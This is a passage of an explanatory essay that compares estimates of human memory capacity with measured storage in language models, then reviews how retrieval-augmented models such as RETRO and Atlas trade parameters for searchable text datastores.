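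Real training data is less clean, and junk text reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures per fact as they did without junk. When a special token marked the useful text, they stored half as much.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings instead, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits in total. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits someone with access to the model would still need to write the string down. If that person needed 104 bits, the model would have stored the other 600. As the researchers added more strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

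This is a lower bound on what the models could hold, since training doesn't necessarily find the best parameter values. The models tested also had at most about 20 million parameters, so applying the rate to a trillion parameters is a big extrapolation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels, and also treats its measurements as amounts the models stored, not as a limit.

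*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the literature on language model storage as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but the practical value of that range is uncertain. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites another group's estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two collections differ, but probably not enough to explain a more than 100-fold difference in parameters.

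### Totals for a brain and a model

The table multiplies these rates by 1e14 synapses and by a trillion parameters. A terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes.

| Source of the rate | Bits per synapse or parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| **Brain with 1e14 synapses** | | |
| *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* | 1.9 to 3.4 | 24 to 43 terabytes |
| Samavat and colleagues | 4.1 to 4.59 | 51 to 57 terabytes |
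| Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | 59 terabytes |
| **Model with 1e12 parameters** | | |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 98 gigabytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 125 gigabytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 250 gigabytes |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 gigabytes |

By these figures, the brain can store about 50 to 600 times as much information as the model. The brain has 100 synapses for each of the model's parameters, so comparing bits instead of counts doesn't change the result much.

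The brain figures are probably too high, though, because they are based on how many states a synapse can be in, while the model figures measure how much information training actually stored. A parameter in the 16-bit format that Morris and colleagues mostly used can take 65,536 values, which would count as 16 bits by the synapse studies' method, yet training stored only about 3.5. When they switched to 32-bit parameters, the rate rose only to 3.8. If synapses also used 22% of their nominal capacity, 4.7 bits would shrink to about 1, and the brain would hold 13 terabytes. Nobody has been able to test this by having a brain memorize random strings until it reaches its capacity.

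### Landauer's measurement of human memory

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, measured what people remember instead of counting synapses. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he estimated that an adult has about 1e9 bits in long-term memory (roughly 125 megabytes), or one bit for every 100,000 synapses.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how Landauer estimated the amount of information people remember. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short pieces of music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could help. Some experiments tested people who had never seen the material, to find out how many answers a person could guess. Landauer converted the difference between the groups into bits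 and divided by the time spent studying. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material, which adds up to somewhat more than 1e9 bits over a lifetime.

Merkle thinks Landauer's estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. It may also miss some of what people retained, because a test detects only the knowledge it covers. Landauer didn't claim to have measured how much a brain could hold, and he titled his follow-up paper *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (Landauer 1988).

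### Byrnes's estimate of 10 gigabytes

Byrnes starts from GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each. He guesses that engineers could compress them to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that the compressed model would still contain 100 times as much information as any human about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, entomology and so on. A person's knowledge of such subjects would then take up about 1 gigabyte, or roughly 1e10 bits.

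Next he estimates how much of the cortex holds this kind of information. Brain scans and studies of patients with brain damage suggest which areas deal with language and general knowledge, and he thinks these make up at least about 10% of the cortex. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the total is about 10 gigabytes, or about 0.001 bits for each of 1e14 synapses.

As a check, he calculates that 25 years of permanently storing 100 bits per second would add up to 10 gigabytes. That rate seems a bit high to him, and it is 50 times Landauer's.

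The measured rates for language models, published after his post, give some support to the first step. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could hold 44 to 79 gigabytes, somewhat less than the 100 he assumed. The factor of 100 between GPT-3 and a person is much less certain, and Byrnes says he is open to arguments that it is far off. If GPT-3 knew only ten times as much as a person, the same calculation would give 100 gigabytes for the cortex.

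Extrapolating from 10% of the cortex to all of it is also questionable, since the other areas handle things like sight, hearing and movement. Byrnes replies that AI models already do "at least decently" at recognising speech, analysing images and controlling robots, and he believes that all of them would compress to less than a gigabyte. He asks what a brain would use hundreds of gigabytes for. But decent performance falls short of human level, so small models can't show how much storage a person's eyesight or dexterity requires. A commenter similarly objected that Byrnes assumes a 2022 language model already stores everything that human-level language needs, which is the hardest part of the problem.

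Byrnes also has to explain why a brain would use 1,000 synapses for each bit. He suggests that the visual cortex learns the same thing many times over and that one fact may take part in many calculations. He also mentions a model of the neuron in which a cluster of ten neighbouring synapses acts as one connection, which alone would account for a factor of ten. He compares the synapse count to the number of cells in a memory chip that keeps three copies of every bit to guard against errors, where counting cells would overstate the chip's capacity threefold.

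### People with exceptional memories

Another commenter, Gunnar Zarncke, brought up Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word, as well as whole telephone directories. At a megabyte each, the books would take up 9 gigabytes. Byrnes thinks efficient coding of the English text might reduce that to about 3 gigabytes, though telephone numbers are harder to compress. In 2024 he called his 10-gigabyte limit "pretty shaky" and said he was more comfortable with a limit of about 100 gigabytes, or about 0.01 bits per synapse.

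Peek's case is a bigger problem for anyone who treats Landauer's figure as a limit, because three gigabytes is more than 20 times Landauer's lifetime total. If Peek learned the books over 40 years, he stored an average of 19 bits per second, day and night, which is well within the 100 bits per second that Byrnes originally allowed. The books alone don't refute the 10-gigabyte estimate, but they show that a human brain can store far more than most people ever do, so a limit based on ordinary people's knowledge may be too low.

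Zarncke added that Peek seemed to draw few connections between the things he had read, and wondered whether exact recall makes it harder to combine ideas. A single unusual case is not enough evidence to establish that it does.

### Whether compact memory costs more computation

Cannell, commenting on Byrnes's post, accepts that the brain's true information capacity is probably much less than 1e14 bytes. He thinks this has no bearing on how large an efficient circuit needs to be, because circuits that save computation and energy are never also compact. He gives the example of a neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene in very few numbers. The program has to use all of them to compute the colour of a single point, so a million numbers require at least a million operations. A search tree needs much more memory but can find the same point in about 20 steps. He sees the language areas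 of the cortex as the large, sparse version of a circuit and a language model as the compact version.

Byrnes's rough comparison with GPT-3, described earlier, left the question largely unresolved. Better evidence comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who tested models of the same kind as Mistral Large 4. A model with 32 alternative blocks, called experts, used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much information per parameter. So there is a trade-off, as Cannell says, but the loss of storage efficiency here was far too small to suggest that the brain needs 1,000 synapses per bit.

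### Whether learning needs the spare capacity

A brain may also need more storage capacity than its knowledge takes up. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than their memories require. In his corrections, Byrnes accepts that spare capacity helps a learner keep track of unlikely hypotheses.

He doubts that this matters much for running an AI, even though he expects human-level AI to keep learning while it works. He guesses that updating the unlikely hypotheses accounts for less than 1% of the brain's spikes through synapses. For everything else, a program could consult a much smaller, compressed set of beliefs. He also suspects that if a network is compressible by 99.9%, somebody can find a way to train the compressed version directly. The commenter who had objected about language pointed out that mathematicians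 can train an idealised network of infinite size without infinite memory, but the training time grows with the square of the number of examples, so the method is useless for large datasets.

Experiments on language models don't clearly favour either side. Morris and colleagues found that small models with spare capacity memorised their training text, and began to do better on new text only once the data exceeded their capacity. So spare capacity doesn't guarantee better learning, at least with standard training. A brain may avoid this problem by learning differently, but then we can infer little from its spare synapses about how many parameters a language model needs.

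### What a small memory would mean for AI

If a person's knowledge takes up at most 100 gigabytes, human-level AI would not need 1e14 parameters just to store it. At 2 bits per parameter, 400 billion parameters would be enough, and at 1 bit, 800 billion. Ten gigabytes would need only a tenth as many. Poor training data could greatly increase these parameter counts. At the rate Allen-Zhu and Li measured with unmarked junk in the training data, a trillion parameters would hold only about 6 gigabytes of useful knowledge.

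The tenfold correction matters more for Byrnes's forecast about gaming cards than he allows, because an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, which is plenty for 10 gigabytes of data but far too little for 100. He says the correction changes little because he had left room for error. His best defence is that most memories are dormant most of the time. If Alice shows Bob a painting, he may not think of the drawing she made of him in eighth grade until she mentions it, so his brain evidently didn't search all his memories. A program could likewise keep most of its knowledge in slower storage and fetch what it needed.

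A small memory would not by itself lower Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, which is based on spike counts, or Cotra's parameter count, which comes from that estimate. Knowledge that needs little storage can still take an enormous amount of experience to acquire.

Enough storage alone would not make a model as capable as a person. If Byrnes is right that GPT-3 held 100 times as much verbal knowledge as any human, it must have lacked something else. He thinks the important human advantage is the ability to work out how to do an unfamiliar task, which he attributes mostly to how brains learn. He admits that some of this ability may be stored knowledge, such as better generalisations from varied experience. The more of it that is stored, the less we can infer from his comparison with GPT-3 about how much memory a human-level system needs.

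## How RETRO matched GPT-3 with a small model and a large text database

In December 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), a language model that searches a database of almost 2 trillion tokens while it predicts text. RETRO has 7.5 billion parameters, but it did about as well on a broad test of text prediction as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Both models are now old and weak, but the result is still the usual starting point for the argument that AI needs far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

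In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) explain that extra parameters help a language model by letting it do more computation on each token and memorise more of its training text. They wanted the larger memory without the extra computation, so they built RETRO with the text stored outside the model.

Earlier language models had also used retrieval, but they searched a few billion tokens at most. kNN-LM (2020) finds passages in Wikipedia that resemble the current one and mixes the tokens that followed them into the model's prediction. It works with any trained model, but the model never processes the retrieved text. REALM (2020) puts retrieved documents in front of the question and trains the search together with the language model, which requires recomputing the search index periodically. RAG (2020) answers questions from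 retrieved passages and starts with an already trained search system. Storage was one obstacle to searching more text, since kNN-LM stores about a thousand numbers for every token, or 15 terabytes for Wikipedia alone.

### How RETRO works

DeepMind's text collection contains web pages, books, news, Wikipedia articles and computer code. A program cuts it into about 28 billion chunks of 64 tokens each. BERT, an older and smaller language model from Google, then turns each chunk into a list of numbers that serves as its search key. Passages on similar subjects tend to get similar keys. BERT is frozen, meaning that its parameters don't change while RETRO trains, so the program has to calculate each key only once. The datastore keeps each key with its chunk and the 64 tokens that followed the chunk in the original document.

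RETRO also cuts the text it is working on into chunks. BERT makes a key for each chunk, and a search program looks for the nearest keys in the datastore. The distance between two keys is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. If keys had only two numbers, a chunk with the key (1, 3) would be at distance 1 from a passage with the key (1, 2) and 25 from one with the key (5, 0), so the search would return the first passage. Checking all 28 billion keys would take too long, so the program uses an approximate method that takes about 10 milliseconds.

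One of DeepMind's test texts was Wikipedia's article on the Tokyo Paralympics, in a version from September 2021, months after the team had collected the datastore. One sentence in it gives the original dates of the Games, 25 August to 6 September 2020. The chunk before that sentence describes the event in general terms. From this chunk's key, the search finds two older passages about the same Games, and both contain the original dates. (One of them dates from before the postponement and still gives 2020 as the plan.)

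A small network with two layers, the encoder, converts the retrieved passages into a form that RETRO's main network can use. The main network draws on them through a step called cross-attention. At each position in the text, it gives every retrieved token a score for how useful that token looks, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of a token = exp(its score) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all retrieved tokens)

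If there were only two retrieved tokens, with scores of 3 and 1, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. The network then adds the weighted average of the retrieved tokens' contents to its calculation. It learns during training which tokens should score highly. When RETRO reaches the dates of the Paralympics, the most useful tokens are the dates in the older passages. Borgeaud and colleagues found that retrieval made RETRO much better at predicting those dates.

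The full name of the step is chunked cross-attention, because each chunk can use only passages that the search found with earlier chunks. Otherwise the search would use the words that RETRO is supposed to predict. The first chunk of a text therefore has no passages to use. During training, DeepMind also excluded passages that came from the document RETRO was working on.

Much of the benefit comes from the text that followed the matching passage in its original document. In a test with a small version of RETRO, using only these continuations gave 56% of the improvement from retrieval, and using only the matching passages gave 22%.

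The new parts add only 8% to the largest model's parameter count, and developers can attach them to a model they have already trained. To do this, DeepMind froze the old parameters and trained the new ones on 3% as much text as the original training used. The resulting model was nearly as good as a RETRO model trained from scratch. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the extra training compute at less than 3.3% of the original, and the extra compute for running the model at less than 10%.

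However, the compute needed to run the model does not account for storage. The index for the full datastore takes up 93 terabytes, more than the 24 to 59 terabytes estimated earlier for the brain's synapses.

### What the datastore added

DeepMind trained RETRO in four sizes, and an ordinary counterpart to each, on the same 419 billion tokens. It compared them by bits per byte, a form of language-modelling loss in which lower is better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its loss on that token is three bits. If the token is a word of four letters, or four bytes, that works out to 0.75 bits per byte.

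In the table, the number before each arrow is the ordinary model's score and the number after it is RETRO's. People wrote or heavily edited the Wikipedia articles after DeepMind collected its datastore.

| Parameters (ordinary model, RETRO) | Web text | New Wikipedia articles | Summaries of articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 million, 172 million | 0.98 → 0.82 | 0.85 → 0.79 | 0.69 → 0.66 |
| 368 million, 425 million | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.73 | 0.63 → 0.61 |
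| 1.3 billion, 1.5 billion | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.71 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.55 |
| 7.0 billion, 7.5 billion | 0.78 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 0.52 → 0.50 |

Retrieval helped models of every size by about the same amount. Borgeaud and colleagues compare the gain to making the model ten times bigger.

That comparison fits the web text but not the other two columns. On web text, RETRO with 425 million parameters scores slightly better than an ordinary model with 7 billion. On the new Wikipedia articles, it doesn't quite reach the ordinary model with 1.3 billion. Interpolating between the rows, we can estimate that retrieval helps as much as making the model more than 15 times larger for web text, two to four times larger for new Wikipedia articles, and only about 1.5 times larger for summaries. These figures are rough because the scores have only two decimal places. The small gain on summaries makes sense,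 since a summary contains only information from the article that the model has just read.

RETRO's performance depended heavily on the size of its datastore. With 4 billion tokens, about the size of English Wikipedia, the largest RETRO model predicted web text no better than it did without retrieval. Its score improved by 0.01 with 36 billion tokens, 0.04 with 360 billion, 0.07 with 900 billion and 0.12 with the full 1.75 trillion, so almost half the gain came from the last doubling. One would expect this pattern if RETRO depended on finding passages that closely match the test text, because doubling the datastore roughly doubles the chance that it contains any given passage. Other explanations are possible, but the pattern is a reason to look closely at matching text.

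The number of retrieved passages, or neighbours, made less difference. RETRO was trained with two neighbours per chunk. At test time, the largest model improved from 0.67 with one neighbour to 0.65 with 30 or 40, but returned to 0.67 with 100. The smallest model stopped improving at about ten neighbours, so larger models seem better at using extra passages.

### The comparison with GPT-3

DeepMind tested RETRO on 16 parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and compared the scores with published results for GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher. Jurassic-1 is a model from AI21 Labs with 178 billion parameters, and Gopher is DeepMind's own model, with 280 billion. The table shows scores for six of the 16 parts, in bits per byte. The average in the last row weights all 16 equally.

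| Part of the Pile | Ordinary model, 7.0 billion | RETRO, 7.5 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Jurassic-1, 178 billion | Gopher, 280 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old books (Project Gutenberg) | 0.803 | 0.400 | 1.163 | 0.890 | 0.652 |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 0.420 | 0.199 | 0.645 | 0.358 | 0.367 |
| Web pages | 0.771 | 0.626 | 0.698 | 0.669 | 0.688 |
| Patents | 0.603 | 0.583 | 0.566 | 0.537 | 0.545 |
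| Mathematics problems | 1.177 | 1.164 | 1.371 | 1.037 | 1.135 |
| Chat about the Ubuntu operating system | 1.200 | 1.178 | 0.946 | 0.857 | 1.081 |
| Average of all 16 parts | 0.774 | 0.670 | 0.811 | 0.705 | 0.694 |

RETRO beats GPT-3 on 13 of the 16 parts, Jurassic-1 on 10 and Gopher on 9. The well-known claim that it needs "25× fewer parameters" is a comparison with GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, and GPT-3 has about 23 times as many parameters as RETRO.

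But the results in the first column weaken the claim as evidence about retrieval. DeepMind's ordinary model has no datastore and 25 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, yet it beats GPT-3 on nine parts and on the average. Most of its advantage is on old books and code, so a likely reason is that its training text resembled the test text more closely than GPT-3's did. Borgeaud and colleagues give a similar explanation for the books on which their ordinary model beats Jurassic-1.

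Gopher is a fairer comparison than GPT-3 because it comes from the same laboratory as RETRO and its training text came from the same collection, although RETRO used a version with more languages. Gopher beats the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on all 16 parts. RETRO is nearly the same size as that model, but with the datastore it beats Gopher on nine of them, even though Gopher has 37 times as many parameters. This result is more impressive than matching GPT-3, and retrieval accounts for much more of it. However, RETRO's largest gains are on old books and code, which people often copy from place to place. Retrieval barely helped on mathematics problems and Ubuntu chat, and Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that the search found no useful passages for them.

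The same problem affects a claim about training compute. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on Gopher, says that retrieval had reached GPT-3's level with more than ten times less training compute. The arithmetic holds up, since the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives about 3.2e23 FLOP for GPT-3 and 1.9e22 for RETRO, a factor of 17. Using BERT to turn the whole datastore into search keys took only about 4e20 FLOP, or 2% of RETRO's total, if BERT had 110 million parameters (its smaller standard size).

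But the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model took about 1.8e22 FLOP to train and was also better than GPT-3 on average. Most of the tenfold reduction in compute would therefore have happened without a datastore.

### How much of the gain is copying

A model that can search 1.75 trillion tokens may find the text it is being tested on. DeepMind therefore removed from its collection every document that was at least 80% similar to a test document, measured by the 13-token sequences they shared. It also removed the Wikipedia articles used in the Wikitext103 test. Many partial copies remained. When RETRO had to predict the article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe, the search found nearly identical text from other websites, and RETRO copied it.

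Copies like this distorted the results on Wikitext103, where retrieval lowered the largest model's perplexity from 10.65 to 2.22. Perplexity is another measure of loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlapping text.

To find out how much overlap mattered in general, the researchers retrieved the ten nearest neighbours of each chunk of test text and measured the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of them. They then recalculated the scores without the most heavily overlapping chunks. At the strictest setting, they kept only chunks that shared at most eight consecutive tokens with a neighbour. RETRO gained more from overlap than the ordinary models did, but it still beat them at this setting. The researchers concluded that only "a modest fraction" of the gain came from test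 text leaking into the datastore and that RETRO could also generalise from what it retrieved.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, questioned the second conclusion. They thought that even a chunk with little overlap might score better because of the few tokens that did match. To test this, they rebuilt the 425-million-parameter RETRO. For each token, they counted how many tokens in a row, ending with that one, also appeared in a retrieved passage.

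Suppose the retrieved passage contains "held in Tokyo from 25 August" and the test text reads "moved to Tokyo from 25 August". If each word is one token, "Tokyo" has an overlap of one because the word before it differs, "from" has an overlap of two, "25" three and "August" four.

Retrieval reduced the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on code and by only 3% on Wikipedia. The reduction came "almost exclusively" from tokens that matched a retrieved passage. Once five tokens in a row matched, the average loss was only 6% of the loss on tokens with no match, which suggests that the model had started copying. On tokens with no match, retrieval sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and on balance it made predictions slightly worse.

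The two analyses are compatible. "25 August to 6 September 2020" is only six words long, so a chunk that shares nothing else with its neighbours would probably pass DeepMind's strictest filter. RETRO would still score better on that chunk by copying the date.

The later experiment was much smaller than the original. Its datastore had 52 billion tokens, about 3% as many as DeepMind's, and the datastore included many duplicates, which encourage copying. The model also trained on at most 2.3 billion tokens, about half a percent of RETRO's total, which may have been too few to learn subtler uses of retrieved text. Norlund and colleagues expect larger versions to improve mostly on tokens that don't match anything, which would not change their conclusion, but they describe this as speculation.

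Their result seems likely to hold at least roughly for the full RETRO, because it fits the large gains on code and old books and the way the gain grew with the datastore. Copying isn't necessarily a flaw. Finding the right date in an older article is what a datastore is for, and it saves the model from memorising the date. But copying does make the comparison of losses less informative, because an ordinary model can reach a low loss only by learning a great deal about language and the world, while RETRO can reach the same loss partly by finding the right passage and copying from it. An equal loss therefore doesn't imply equal ability at anything else.

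### Answering questions

DeepMind also tested RETRO on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. After further training on such questions, and with 20 Wikipedia passages for each one, RETRO answered 45.5% correctly. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter model answered 30.4% correctly without retrieval. RETRO did better than REALM (40.4%) and slightly better than RAG (44.5%), but Fusion-in-Decoder, which was designed to answer questions from retrieved passages, had already reached 51.4%, and an improved version had reached 54.7%. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that RETRO's main network relies too little on the encoder's output.

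Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, found evidence for this in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* They built their own version of RETRO, which at first scored 40.9%. When they put the most relevant passage directly into the main network's input and sent the others through the encoder as before, the score rose to 54.1%.

Meta's *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) built on the Fusion-in-Decoder design and trained the search and the language model together. If a document made the correct answer more probable, training adjusted the search to rank that document higher. With only 64 training questions, Atlas, which has 11 billion parameters, answered 42.4% of Natural Questions correctly, almost three percentage points more than PaLM, which has 540 billion. With the full set of training questions, it reached 64.0%,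 eight points above the previous record.

A ratio of 49 to 1 is even better than RETRO's, and it can't be an artefact of loss because it is based on correct answers. But a datastore should help most on a test of factual recall. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams that also require some reasoning, Izacard and colleagues report that Atlas matched or beat models with 15 times as many parameters.

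The saving in running compute is smaller as well, because Atlas has to process every document it retrieves. Izacard and colleagues estimate compute as proportional to the number of documents times the number of parameters. With 20 documents, as in their worked example, an 11-billion-parameter model does about as much arithmetic as a 220-billion-parameter model processing one. Atlas would therefore use only about 2.5 times less compute than PaLM if PaLM's prompt were as long as a single document, though the saving would be larger if the prompt contained many example questions. RETRO mostly avoids this extra compute because its encoder is so small.

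### NVIDIA's larger RETRO models

DeepMind never released RETRO, and its paper focused on loss, so the NVIDIA group trained their own versions with up to 9.5 billion parameters and tested them on a wider range of tasks. Their datastore held the same 330 billion tokens that the models trained on, so RETRO could not retrieve any text that the ordinary models hadn't trained on.

The gain was smaller than DeepMind's. RETRO with 148 million parameters had a perplexity of 12.99, slightly better than the 13.18 of an ordinary model with 410 million. RETRO with 410 million reached 10.06, against 10.18 for an ordinary model with 1.5 billion. Retrieval therefore improved perplexity about as much as making the model three or four times larger, which is close to the estimate above for DeepMind's results on new Wikipedia articles.

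Wang and colleagues compared RETRO with the ordinary models on nine standard language tests. RETRO did much better on the tests that depended on knowledge and about the same on the others. Its writing was about 21% less repetitive and moderately more accurate. Human judges rated its fluency at 3.826 out of 5, almost the same as the ordinary model's 3.818.

Later in 2023, much the same group built a far larger version, described in *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023). They took an ordinary model with 43 billion parameters, added RETRO's extra parts to make 48 billion, and trained it on another 100 billion tokens with retrieval. This added only 2.58% to the computing time used to train the original model. Smaller models trained the same way reached a perplexity comparable to that of ordinary models four times as large. The group had no ordinary model larger than 43 billion parameters,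 so they could not check whether the 48-billion-parameter version also matched one four times its size. Its advantage over an ordinary model of about its own size was at least as large as the advantage at 8 billion parameters.

A factor of about four therefore looks like a better general estimate than 25 for how much this kind of retrieval helps text prediction. For models trained on the same amount of text, retrieval would also cut training compute to about a quarter. The factor could be much higher for text that closely matches the datastore and close to one for text that doesn't depend on outside facts.

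RETRO was also far behind GPT-3 at answering questions, even though it had equalled GPT-3 on the Pile and the task depends heavily on facts. Wang and colleagues list scores for models that had no further training on the questions. The original RETRO got 8.9% on Natural Questions and 36.0% on TriviaQA, while GPT-3, without retrieval, got 14.6% and 64.3%.

Part of the problem was that models of this kind follow instructions poorly. Wang and colleagues trained their 48-billion-parameter RETRO model and an ordinary 43-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. They then put retrieved or supplied passages in both models' prompts as ordinary text. On eight short-answer and reading-comprehension tests, the RETRO model scored about 6% higher in relative terms than the ordinary one.

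Then they switched off the retrieval encoder, which left a network of the same design and size as the ordinary model. It did slightly better than with the encoder on, beating the ordinary model by an average of 7%. On Natural Questions, for example, the ordinary model got 37.0%, RETRO with its encoder 38.6%, and RETRO without it 38.9%.

RETRO's special machinery was therefore unnecessary after training, at least for these tasks. This is probably because, as Wang and colleagues hypothesize, training with retrieval had made the main network better at using whatever information it was given. Retrieval still mattered, because the passages remained in the prompt throughout. The comparison was a little unfair to the encoder, since the researchers had also switched it off during instruction training, for lack of suitable passages to retrieve. It might have been more useful if it had taken part in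 that training.

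## What retrieval can replace and what still depends on model size

Suppose someone asks a language model how old Australia's first prime minister was when he took office. To answer from memory, the model needs Edmund Barton's date of birth (18 January 1849) and the date he took office (1 January 1901). It also needs enough English to work out which dates the question is about, and it has to subtract them correctly. The answer is 51 rather than 52 because his birthday was still 17 days away.

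A model's parameters have to hold facts and let the model use language and reason about the text in front of it. A datastore could supply Barton's dates, but it is much harder to see how it could supply the grammar or the subtraction.

These jobs overlap somewhat. A retrieved passage may contain a worked example, which helps with reasoning, and a model without stored knowledge of genes will gain little from a paper on mutations. The distinction still matters because a small model that matches a large one on a test of facts may fall far behind on other tests. RETRO gained most by copying matching text, and Atlas did best on factual questions, so their datastores probably replaced stored facts more than anything else.

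### Dividing text between training and a datastore

A developer with a fixed amount of text can train a model on all of it or keep some back for the model to search. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off by training models from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. The models used an open design called OLMo-2 and came in six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters. The datastores they searched held at most 20 billion tokens from the same collection. Some datastores contained only text that the model had not been trained on, and others contained text from its training data.

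For each test question, a search program found five passages of up to 900 tokens and placed them before it. The nine tests covered school science, common sense and general knowledge. The main measure was the perplexity of the correct answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability.

Singh and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

loss = P(N, D) − C × (N ÷ 1e9)^−δ × (D ÷ 10N)^−ζ × log(1 + η × R ÷ 1e9)

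N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore. P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval, as given by an ordinary scaling law. Everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each test.

For Natural Questions, the test of factual questions that DeepMind also used, δ is about 0.60 and ζ about 0.26. A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore gains four times as much from the same datastore, if both trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. Training a model on ten times more text nearly halves its gain. The signs of these constants were the same on seven of the nine tests, so by this measure retrieval generally helped small and lightly trained models most.

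The formula had an average error of about 6% on results it had not been fitted to. When it was fitted to the five larger models and used to predict the smallest, the error was 33%.

A datastore with just one token per parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest gain that Singh and colleagues observed, and datastores up to 20 times larger added little. For the smallest model, one token per parameter is 30 million tokens, about as much text as a few hundred books. A random sample of the web that small will rarely contain the answer to an obscure question.

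Much of this gain therefore probably did not come from looking up facts. When the researchers read some of the retrieved passages, they found that the passages were often on the right topic but did not contain the answer. A passage about medieval London might make the correct name more probable because it contains similar names. Occasionally a passage did supply the missing fact. When asked when the first Australian prime minister was elected, one model answered 1977 without retrieval and 1901 with it. Retrieval also changed the answer to a question about when anyone was last on the moon from "200 years ago" to 1972.

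This is very different from RETRO, which got almost half its gain on web text from the last doubling of an already huge datastore. RETRO was predicting ordinary text, which probably has more near-copies in the datastore than test questions do.

### Why a much larger datastore might still help

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, searched 1.4 trillion tokens, 70 times as many as the largest datastore above. Their system also put retrieved documents directly into the model's input. This was the first test of how well models do tasks other than text prediction with so much text to search, because earlier work with RETRO had used its trillion-token datastores only to measure text prediction and switched to Wikipedia for answering questions. Larger datastores improved both text prediction and results on tasks that depend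 on knowledge.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. In the formula, the gain grows with the logarithm of the datastore's size, so it keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Going from 20 billion tokens to 1.4 trillion would increase the gain by about a quarter. That estimate may be too high, because the measured gains levelled off faster than the formula predicts (for a model with a billion parameters, the formula puts only 82% of the gain at one token per parameter). The extrapolation is also long, and the tasks differ. The early plateau is weak evidence that a small datastore is enough for rare facts.

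The 2026 experiment adds a control for what the model had already read. For models with 728 million parameters or more, a datastore made from the model's own training text produced 72% to 92% as much gain as one made from unseen text. The advantage of unseen text was largest for lightly trained models and mostly disappeared with more training.

A model can evidently be trained on a fact and still be unable to use it later. That fits the experiments with invented biographies, in which models needed hundreds of exposures to a fact to store it efficiently. Most facts on the web don't appear that often.

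*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing with standard, mostly open training datasets. On the multiple-choice exams of MMLU, retrieving from the training data helped about as much as using five times the training compute. Splitting that increase equally between parameters and text would multiply each by about 2.2, the square root of five, while using it all on parameters would multiply them by five. Either way, the saving in parameters is far smaller than RETRO's factor of 25.

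Exchange rates like these depend heavily on how much more training would improve the model. Singh and colleagues calculated how many extra training tokens one datastore token was worth. On Natural Questions, it was worth 0.23 when the model had been trained on about one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten tokens per parameter and 13.6 at a hundred. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the values ran from 678 to 1,951. They were so high because more training barely improved the models on that test, so matching even a small gain from retrieval would have taken an enormous number of training tokens.

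### Better probabilities and better answers

The pattern reversed when Singh and colleagues scored the models on whether they chose the right answer. On all six multiple-choice tests where they could fit the formula to accuracy, larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval.

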